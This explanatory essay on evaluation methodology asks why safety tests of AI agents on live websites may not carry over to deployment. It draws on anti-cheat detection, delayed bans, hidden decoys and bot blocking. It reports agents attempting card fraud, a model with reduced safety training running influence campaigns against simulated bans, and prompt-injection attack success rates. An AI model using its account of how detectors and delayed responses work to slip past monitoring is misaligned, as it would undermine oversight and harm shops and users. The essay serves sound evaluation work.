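Part of the anti-cheat software runs on the player's computer. It scans the game's memory for known cheats, checks the game's files for changes and looks for suspicious programs. Many systems also put a component in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because a cheat running there can feed false information to any ordinary program. Some look for virtual machines or use the computer's security hardware to verify the system. Other checks run on the company's servers, which record every player's actions. According to *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), these records make some cheating easier to detect, since cheaters have to outperform other players to win.

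*If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) assesses four widely used kernel-level anti-cheat systems against seven traits of rootkits, a type of malware that hides deep in a computer. The traits include starting up with the computer, sending out information and being hard to remove. The paper uses analyses by security researchers and cheat developers to give one point per trait, and calls any system with four or more points rootkit-like. FACEIT Anti-Cheat scored five, Riot Games' Vanguard four, BattlEye three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and Vanguard would fall below it if one of its four points were judged differently.

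Easy Anti-Cheat refuses to start a game in a virtual machine, while FACEIT bans players for installing its software on one. An evaluator who runs a game-playing agent in a virtual machine could therefore lose their FACEIT account. Easy Anti-Cheat also identifies a banned player's computer by its parts, so a new account on the same test machine would not get around a ban.

### Why companies delay bans

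Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that Riot often detects a cheater in its shooter Valorant immediately but waits before issuing a ban. If the ban came at once, a cheat maker could keep changing the cheat and testing it on new accounts until they learned what Riot had detected. Delaying the ban slows down each test, so the detection method stays useful for longer. In the meantime, other players lose matches to someone Riot knows is cheating, and the company was working on a way to give those players back their ranking points.

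The length of the delay varies. In League of Legends, another Riot game, cheaters used to play more than 45 games before a ban. That number fell below 10 after Riot introduced Vanguard there in 2024. Phillip Koskinas, who directs Riot's anti-cheat work and writes as mirageofpenguins, describes even that delay as mostly deliberate in */dev*. FACEIT typically bans a flagged account within a week, and Dorner and Klausner give the same reason for the wait.

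Valve, which makes Counter-Strike, also delayed bans in a case that its head, Gabe Newell, described in 2014. Its software detected cheat programs contacting their sellers' servers and marked the players for a later ban, which 570 of them received. According to GameWatcher's *Gabe Newell addresses evil VAC concerns* (2014), this check worked for only 13 days before the sellers changed their methods.

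Other companies ban players in waves. In August 2024, EA wrote that it regularly did this in its shooter Apex Legends and also banned individual players between waves. It counted 209,777 bans in June and July, including 16,523 for botting. Lilly (2026) reports in *No Crying Foul* that the publisher 2K Games promised tougher action in August 2026 and permanently banned players en masse in September. A wave can hide what triggered a ban, much as a delay does, because players who did different things at different times lose their accounts together.

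A cheat maker who changes one thing and waits for a ban is running the same kind of experiment as an evaluator who compares two harnesses, so a delay that misleads the cheat maker would also mislead the evaluator. Suppose a service detects an agent immediately but closes accounts only every 30 days. A three-day test that starts on a random day has a one in ten chance of including a closure. Otherwise, the evaluator would conclude that the service accepts the agent, although users who ran it for a month would lose their accounts.

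An online shop will usually want to stop a known fraudster's payment right away, because it may lose the goods if the payment goes through. Waiting does less harm when someone is copying prices or opening accounts in bulk, and Cloudflare gives much the same reason as Riot for hiding its response to scrapers. Delayed responses are therefore probably a bigger problem for tests of scraping than for tests of payment fraud.

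### Hidden changes to the game

Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, sometimes keeps detected cheaters in the game to study them. According to Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023), the game can take away their weapons, make honest players invisible to them, and add decoys that copy a real player's movements and that only flagged players can detect. Before banning these cheaters, Activision keeps them "in the dark" while it collects data that helps it find others with similar software.

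Activision also uses decoys to test players it suspects of cheating. It places a hidden decoy near the suspect, and reacting to it reveals cheating because an honest player would not know it was there. Another measure slowed cheaters down and sometimes changed their controls, so that the key for walking forwards made them walk backwards. This worked well in testing, but Activision withdrew it because a slow-moving opponent distracted everyone else in the match. The measures that stay in use are therefore likely to be the ones other players don't notice.

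An agent given reversed controls would look clumsy, and one facing invisible opponents would look unobservant. An evaluator would probably attribute both to the model's lack of ability.

A company can also change who a suspect plays with. Raevenlord's *Suspected Call of Duty Cheaters to be Matchmade Together* reports a plan to match suspected cheaters with each other. If a game flagged an AI agent as a suspect and did this, a test of how the agent treats other players would measure how it behaves among suspected cheaters.

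When BattlEye's software reports a player, the system may send extra scans to the player's computer instead of banning them. Riot Games' */dev* describes giving riskier players different checks and using "seemingly arbitrary bans" to hide detection methods. So two test accounts can face different checks in the same game.

### Testing anti-cheat from outside

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), the most systematic comparison of client-side defences, shows that an outside test can easily miss hidden or delayed responses. The researchers examined 11 popular shooters in late 2023 using 14 small experiments, most of which tested one defence each, such as whether a game notices a changed file. They ran every experiment in the game's menu and during a match, allowing up to two full games for a reaction. A defence counted as successful if the attempt failed immediately, or if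 the game crashed or banned the account in the same session.

Valorant and Fortnite had the strongest defences. Call of Duty's Warzone detected none of the kernel-level experiments even though its anti-cheat runs in the kernel, while Overwatch 2 did well without a kernel component. Counter-Strike 2, Team Fortress 2 and Battlefield 1 came last.

Collins and colleagues point out that some games may detect an attempt to cheat and deliberately delay the punishment. Battlefield 1 relies mostly on server statistics, and Counter-Strike 2 reportedly uses machine learning on its servers, but the experiments triggered neither. In the study, "no detection" means that nothing visible happened within two games. Anyone who reports that an agent was not detected would also need to state how long they waited.

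Data on cheat prices and availability suggest that the ranking is broadly right about the client-side defences. Cheats cost more for games with stronger defences (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and were available less of the time (−0.77). The three cheats that the researchers tracked for Battlefield 1 were available 98% of the time, so its server statistics don't seem to have hindered the sellers much. These correlations come from only 11 games, and the availability figures come from the sellers' own status pages.

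### Detection that needs many players

Statistical detection requires data on many players. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) notes that high detection rates in research often depend on large labelled datasets and on cheats that behave consistently. Smaller studios often can't collect that much data, so they use simple rules or third-party products instead.

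When Riot prepared to release Valorant on consoles, it had no data on console cheats, so its anti-cheat team cheated in internal playtests to produce examples. The resulting detectors caught some players within hours of the launch. By the end of the first weekend the team had far more data, and Chavez says the detectors improved with each revision. A player could therefore go undetected on the first day and be banned later for the same behaviour.

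An agent's behavior might likewise become conspicuous only when many copies are running. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, and 1% of visitors go from the search page to the payment form in under 20 seconds, as the agent always does. One fast visit wouldn't stand out among the roughly 10,000 that happen every day. That number varies by about 100 from day to day by chance alone, so nobody would notice an evaluator's 20 runs. If 5,000 users send the agent to the shop on one day, the count rises to about 15,000. Real traffic varies by more than chance, but a 50% increase would still stand out, and the shop could look for what the extra visits had in common.

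None of the companies or researchers draws this conclusion about agents. If it is correct, an agent may reach the payment form without trouble in a small test before release, then be blocked because the product has become popular. A test can also trigger blocks that ordinary use would not, because a hundred runs from one office in an afternoon form a cluster that the same number of users spread across a country would not.

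### Exclusion because of the equipment

Players cannot enter League of Legends unless they are running Riot's anti-cheat software, Vanguard, which checks for virtual machines. After Riot introduced it, the time bots spent in the game fell from more than a million hours a day to under 5,000. These figures include only the bots Riot could identify, so they would miss any that passed for people. Still, a fall of over 99% shows how much automated play a company can stop by checking players' computers before a game starts.

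Hardware attestation could exclude test equipment in the same way. *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* (Koskinas, June 2026) announced that Vanguard would no longer have to start with the computer if the machine passed certain security checks. One check uses a record, protected by the computer's security chip, of the drivers Windows has loaded since startup. About 34% of weekly players already had fully secured machines, and only about 3% had hardware that could not meet the requirements.

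Most players can ignore these checks, but Riot imposes some hardware requirements on accounts that seem too much like bots or cheaters. A test account might therefore start without difficulty on a machine that doesn't meet them, then lose access once its play looks suspicious. The same agent could keep playing on a customer's newer computer.

Koskinas also argues that Riot must raise its barriers as AI models make botting easier. He compares AI players to motorbikes in a 100-metre race and thinks they should compete separately from humans. So a game-playing agent may be unwelcome in ranked matches even if it runs on approved hardware and doesn't use cheats.

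### Wrongful bans

Anti-cheat systems also punish players who haven't cheated. An Apex Legends update on 18 November 2026 wrongly banned about 1,000 players (Kicevski, 2026, *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error*). The developers switched off the faulty detection and withdrew all the bans (Adam, 2026, *Apex Legends*). In January, Valve reversed what it called a small number of mistaken bans in Counter-Strike 2, which PCGamesN covered after dozens of complaints (*Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players*, 2026).

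A wrongful ban can also result from a combination of signals. In September 2026, Call of Duty banned a professional player during a public trial of a new game. *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player* (Parreno, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that separate detections had overlapped in an unusual way. The company quickly lifted the ban, but Parreno asks whether it would have done the same for a less prominent player. *Battlefield 6 Player Sues EA for Allegedly Wrongfully Banning Their Account* (Co, 2026) reports that another player had to sue EA over a permanent ban, and won.

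Reliable rates of mistaken bans are hard to find. Riot says fewer than one in 10,000 League of Legends bans are mistaken, but that figure can include only the mistakes it has recognised and reversed. The figure also excludes bans on stolen accounts, where the cheating was real but the owner was innocent. In Valorant, Riot eventually reverses 4% of cheating bans because the account had been stolen. PUBG's *Strengthening Anti-Cheat Measures and Future Plans* says stricter penalties may lead to more false bans and calls this unavoidable.

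Riot has also locked accounts because their owners had borrowed or bought a computer it had already banned. An evaluator using second-hand test machines could lose accounts the same way and blame the agent. A ban on a test account is therefore weak evidence of misconduct by the agent, or even of successful detection. An agent that lost its Apex Legends account on 18 November might have kept it if it had been tested a day earlier.

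## How can one tell that a safety result will not carry over?

An evaluator can often find out that a safety result won't hold for every customer, even though showing that it will is impossible. To do this, the evaluator lists how the harness differs from deployment, makes reference runs that change one difference at a time, repeats a reference run to see how much outcomes vary on their own, records why every run ended, and checks later for delayed restrictions.

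Suppose a company sells the gift-card agent as a service. The agent runs on the company's servers, signs its requests and logs in to customers' shop accounts. An outside evaluator tested the same model from an office and found that it rarely bought a card with a stranger's details.

### Listing the differences

| | Evaluator's harness | Customers' use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unsigned requests | Requests with the company's signature |
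| Network | One office address | The company's published addresses |
| Device | Windowless browser, emptied before each run | Cloud browser with saved cookies |
| Account history | A week old, no purchases | Often years old, with purchases |
| Session length | One minute, straight to the gift card | Ten minutes, several errands |
| Number of copies | 200 runs in an afternoon | Thousands of customers across the country |

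Session length and the number of copies belong on the list because both affect how easily a shop recognises the agent.

The evaluator will not know some entries and should write "unknown" for those instead of guessing. If nobody has built a product around the model yet, the right-hand column describes an assumed product, and the result holds only for that product.

### Changing one difference at a time

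The most useful reference run is usually the one closest to deployment, which in this case uses the finished product with an established account. If its results match the harness results about as often as they match those of a repeat run, there is little to explain. Otherwise, the evaluator can start from the harness and change one thing at a time, such as only the network or only the account. On a live shop, these runs should use a harmless task that stops at the payment form.

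Evaluators should do the runs they are comparing close together in time and in random order, so that they don't mistake a change in the shop's rules for an effect of the harness.

Changing one feature of a browser at a time can show which changes lead sites to refuse it. Chen and colleagues did this with 1,028 popular sites that served pages to a full Chrome browser on a university network. When they changed only the declared name, to ChatGPT-User, 19.3% of the sites refused the browser. When they kept Chrome's name but switched to a windowless browser, 12.9% did.

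The effects of the declared name and the browser software overlap. Once a program declared an AI name, changing the browser software changed the refusal rate by at most six percentage points, because sites that refuse the name do so whatever software sends it. Adding up effects from separate runs would therefore overstate their combined effect. In other cases adding can understate it, for instance if a shop accepts a new device or a new network but not both at once. The evaluator therefore needs at least one run with all the changes together.

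*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) separates this kind of test, which keeps the agent fixed and varies the conditions to learn their effect, from a comparison of two models, which gives both the same conditions. Neither test can substitute for the other. For example, two models may rank the same way in an office harness and in the product, while both do far more harm in the product.

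### How much outcomes vary by themselves

Two runs of the same errand can end differently even when the harness stays the same. The agent may click a different link, or the shop may sell out of the item. The evaluator has to measure this variation before attributing a difference to the shop's defences.

Suppose the evaluator gives the agent 300 harmless errands at 15 shops and records whether it reaches the payment form on each. Two reference runs with the finished product differ on 12 errands, or 4%. A run in the test harness differs from the first reference run on 39, or 13%. Ordinary variation would account for about 4 of the 13 points, which leaves an excess of 9 points, or 27 errands.

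The excess is evidence that the set-up affected the outcome, but it doesn't show in which direction. If only the product reached the form in 33 of the 39 cases, and only the harness did in the other 6, the harness lowered the reach rate by 9 points. If the split was 20 to 19, the two reach rates are almost equal, but the set-ups reached the form on different errands. That would matter if the errands that failed only in the harness were mostly the expensive ones.

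The excess also does not show what caused it, because everything in the table of differences changed at once. It gives no evidence about whether the agent is willing to commit fraud, since none of the errands asked it to.

With 300 errands, the excess is between roughly 5 and 13 points after allowing for sampling error. With the same percentages from 100 errands, the range would be roughly 2 to 16 points. A small comparison that finds no excess is weak evidence of equal treatment. With 30 errands and one disagreement in each comparison, the true excess could still be several points.

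These ranges treat the errands as independent, but errands at the same shop are not. If two shops blocked the harness throughout, they could produce all 27 extra disagreements even if the other 13 shops treated it normally. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that, on realistic benchmarks, intervals that ignore this kind of dependence can miss the true value more than half the time.

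They recommend a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the collected results and measures how much the estimate varies. They redraw tasks within each app but keep the list of apps fixed, because the benchmark's designers chose the apps deliberately. This suits a claim about these 15 shops. To support a claim about online shops in general, the evaluator would have to redraw the shops too, and with only 15 the range of estimates would be wide.

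Subtracting the disagreement between reference runs can also hide an effect. Suppose the agent reaches the form in a random half of its reference runs, and the shop blocks every run with the harness. Two reference runs disagree half the time, and so do a reference run and a test run. The excess disagreement is therefore zero, even though the share of runs that reach the form fell from 50% to 0%.

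Repeating the test run as well solves this. If the agent gets through with probability *p* in one set-up and *q* in the other, the evaluator can subtract the average disagreement within the two set-ups:

excess = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

In the blocked-harness example, this gives 0.5², or 25 points. In the 300-errand example, the excess stays at 9 points if two test runs also disagree on 4% of errands. Comparing the two reach rates directly is even simpler and should come first.

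Grading errors add to the variation. A human audit found that the language model that graded agents for Pham-Dinh and colleagues was right on 92.2% of outcomes. If such a grader's mistakes were independent, two runs with the same true outcome would get different grades about 14% of the time, more than the 13% in the example. Mistakes probably recur on the same task, so the real figure would be lower. Still, for an outcome as simple as reaching a payment form, a record of the page's address is more reliable than a model's grade.

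### Recording why each run ended

To trace an excess to its cause, the evaluator needs to know why each run stopped. The agent may have refused or lacked the skill, the site may have blocked it, the harness may have crashed, or the evaluator's safeguard may have ended the run. Some endings will remain unexplained, and "unknown" is a better label for those than "refusal".

Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which a model declines a task, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. A soft refusal looks a lot like an agent stuck on a page that never finishes loading. They also cite findings that tool errors cause more than half of failed tasks on some benchmarks, so a failure often doesn't show that the model was reluctant.

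Logs should include everything the agent received before it started, each step with the environment's reply, and the grader's instructions and decision. For a shop test, the evaluator should also save every page as it arrived, along with the time, network address and account. The evaluator can then compare the catalogue served to the test harness with the one served to the product and notice differences such as missing gift cards.

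Failures in the evaluator's own test setup need separate treatment. *DynSTEER* (2026) compared two ways of evaluating agents on coding tasks and removed both runs of a pair whenever the task's software would not load. This kept the comparison fair but left only 39 of 100 sampled tasks, which the paper reports as a limitation. Removing the pair makes sense when the fault has nothing to do with the agent or the site. If a shop blocks one run and admits the other, the pair should stay in the results because it is evidence that the site treated the two runs differently.

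### Returning later

Some services restrict an account only days or weeks after detecting automation, as game companies often do. The evaluator can check for this by running a harmless task from every test account after a day, a week and a month. The evaluator can also open a few accounts at the same time and never give them to the agent, to see how many the service restricts anyway. The published result should include the waiting time.

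Requesting the same pages again later also helps to separate real differences from chance. Chen and colleagues found 41 pages that seemed to treat an ordinary Chrome request differently, which could only be a false alarm. When they requested those pages again four or five days later, only 5 gave the same result, whereas almost all refusals of requests using AI names recurred. A difference that recurs is hard to attribute to chance, though one that disappears may still have been real if the site changed its rules.

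### Warning signs in a published result

Readers of a safety test report usually can't make reference runs, but they can look for signs that the result won't carry over. The clearest sign is a low or missing reach rate. Suppose that only 20 of 200 runs reached the payment form, and none of them ended in a purchase. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives a margin of zero when there are no events, so D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which here runs from 0 to 16%. Counting all 200 runs as chances to commit fraud would narrow that interval to 0 to 2%.

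A low reach rate also weakens the evidence from a clean result. Kaur calculates how much a harm-free test should shift belief between two possible harm rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. After 458 clean runs, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall to a tenth of what they were. If only 30% of those runs reached the safety-relevant choice, about 137 count, and the odds only halve.

An acceptable average can hide blocks that fall on the riskiest tasks. For example, only 5% of runs may be blocked, but those may be all the runs that involved payment. If most blocks come from one provider, such as Cloudflare, a single change to its rules could alter the agent's access to many sites at once. The result then depends on one company's settings more than the number of sites suggests.

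Results that merge refusals with blocks, or with failures in general, can't support a claim about the agent's choices.

A safety result doesn't cover apps that were left out of the test, even if every run went smoothly. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks on 108 live websites, excludes tasks that involve spending real money, sending emails or using private account data. Excluding them protects outsiders and is sensible in a test of ability, but a safety evaluator who borrowed the remaining tasks would learn little about fraud, because they don't include the actions that cause it.

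A safety result that changes with the network or device has no single value for deployment. Suppose an agent's harm rate is 2% on rented servers and 12% on home connections. If four-fifths of customers use it at home and the rest use it on rented servers, the expected rate is 10%, five times the rate measured on servers alone. Evaluators should report both rates until they know how customers connect.

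The last sign is that the deployed product has a verified identity but the evaluator tested it without that identity. Sites that block an unsigned test harness may readily admit the signed product, as they did with Anthropic's page-fetching service. The product then has more opportunities to do harm than the test agent had, so the test overstates its safety.

### What researchers and developers report

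Researchers who crawl the web have faced the same problem for longer, and their papers rarely contain the information a reader would need. Gundelach and colleagues screened 132 papers from seven leading conferences on security, privacy and the web, and kept 81 from 2020 to 2025 in which automated browsers visited several sites. They scored each paper on reproducibility and on its attention to bot detection. A second researcher independently scored 20 of the papers and agreed with the first on 94% of the ratings.

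83% of the papers did not discuss blocking, and 5% quantified it. When a paper doesn't mention blocking, readers can't tell whether no site blocked the crawler, the researchers didn't report the blocking, or they silently dropped the blocked sites. On average, the papers covered 2.4 of seven items on failures and bot detection, and none covered all seven.

Gundelach and colleagues ask future researchers to report at least the browser, its version, whether it had a visible window, the block rate, the companies that deliver the sampled sites, and what concealment they used, if any. The table lists the survey's seven items, each with a suggested counterpart for agent safety tests.

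| Item in the survey | Papers that reported it (%) | Counterpart in an agent safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in general | 46 | Cause of every ending |
| Blocks | 5 | Reach rate, with blocks by task type and provider |
| Visible or hidden browser window | at most 53 | Browser or phone, with version |
| Declared name | 20 | Declared name and any signature |
| Timing of requests | at most 10 | Number of runs per site, account and hour |
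| Network | 56 | Network and account history |
| Concealment | 32 | Concealment, including modes that the software switches on itself |

An agent test also needs the dates of the runs, the disagreement between repeated reference runs and the waiting time for delayed restrictions.

Some recent safety benchmarks avoid most of these items by keeping the agent away from real services. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tests whether agents do harm when they use risky add-ons for innocent requests. It replaces every outside service with a local stand-in that records what the agent tried to do. No website can block the run, and the evaluator can count an unsafe attempt even though it has no effect. Network and account history therefore don't matter, but the test doesn't measure what real services would have allowed.

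System cards, in which developers describe a new model and its tests, include similar experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a refusal rate of 85.71% for Mythos 5.1 on 112 harmful computer tasks in a sandbox. This rate counts refusals directly, so failing a task for lack of skill should not raise it.

In another of the card's tests, a version of the model with reduced safety training ran influence campaigns on simulated social media with account bans and rate limits. At the highest difficulty, its median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Anthropic cautions that success with simulated users may not carry over to real people. Success against simulated bans may not carry over either, because a real platform may detect the campaign by other signs and react differently.

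The card also includes a good example of how to report blocks. In tests of planted instructions, Anthropic's safety filters sometimes passed a request to an older model, as they would for customers. This happened in roughly half of the coding runs, fewer than 10% of the runs with other tools or a computer screen, and 23% of runs overall. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the older model handled and in four of the 5,471 that the new one handled. These successes are too few to rule out a considerable difference between the two rates, but readers can see how often the fallback occurred and in which kinds of runs. Evaluators could break down site blocks in the same way.

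The choice of denominator matters in browser tests too. Anthropic's page on prompt injection defences gives attack success as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered, so an attack that never reached the model does not count as one it resisted. With improved safeguards, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.4%, but readers also need to know which attacks each model encountered.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was much less likely than its predecessor to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in "realistic browsing" environments. The overview, a short summary that refers readers to a full system card, does not describe the environments or give a reach rate, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the agent worked on live sites or copies.

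### What the procedure cannot fix

If the shop also recognises the reference run, the two runs will agree and the evaluator will find no excess, just as when malware recognises every sandbox in a comparison. A person shopping at home is a better reference than another program, but people take different routes through a shop, and few evaluators can recruit enough of them.

Sites with strict defences are also the most likely to drop out of a comparison. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a site counted only if it served all the comparison Chrome requests. When they repeated the main sweep a few days later, 816 sites no longer qualified. Of these, 48% had refused AI names in the first sweep, far above the average across sites. The evaluator can at least list the sites that dropped out, so that readers do not mistake the rest for a full sample.

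Without a human baseline, even the direction of the error may be unclear. Gundelach and colleagues give the example of studies that count sites with browser-tracking scripts. If the blocked sites track visitors more than others do, the count is too low. But challenge pages also contain such scripts, so the count may be too high if a researcher mistakes these pages for ordinary ones. The same uncertainty applies to the payment checks of blocked shops.

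Paired runs also can't reveal a difference from deployment that both runs share. If the evaluator uses the same invented delivery address in every run, and the shop treats that address as suspicious, both runs will be affected equally, however many times they are repeated. The evaluator can find the problem only by suspecting the address and changing it, so the rest of the procedure can find only problems caused by differences already on the list.

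No procedure can keep the environment from changing after the test. WebVoyager's designers tried to exclude websites with CAPTCHAs, but Akkil and colleagues report that two of its sites, Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary, now show them intermittently. *CAP* warns that its scores will drift as websites change. A safety result should therefore include its test dates, and a new test should follow events such as the product gaining a verified identity, a jump in the number of users, or new rules at a large provider.

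### When only a narrower claim holds

A result that doesn't carry over to deployment can still support a claim about behavior under the test conditions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* recommends stating those conditions in the claim, and treats controlled and live tests as complements that can't replace each other.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) rates how well a test's results carry over and gives separate ratings for the test's other qualities. In one example, an attack detector for water plants is tested on a physical model plant with real controllers. The model plant gets strong ratings for containment, realistic networking and what testers can observe. Its rating for transfer to a particular plant is weak, because that plant may have a different layout and give attackers different access. A detailed copy of an online shop could also deserve strong ratings for those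 other qualities and a weak one for transfer.

If the evaluator ran the fraud test only on a replica, the claim should be about the replica: "The agent tried to pay with a stranger's card in 5% of runs on a copy of the shop." To extend the claim to the live shop, the evaluator would need evidence beyond the replica's realistic design that the agent makes similar choices on both. This evidence could come from harmless tasks in which the agent can also decide to stop.

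If some live sites blocked the agent, the safety result applies only to the sites it reached. Suppose the agent reached the payment form at 12 of 15 shops and attempted fraud in 5% of the runs there. The evaluator can report that rate for the 12 shops and name the other three. Reporting it as the rate for all 15 assumes that the agent would behave the same way at the shops that blocked it, which no run tested.
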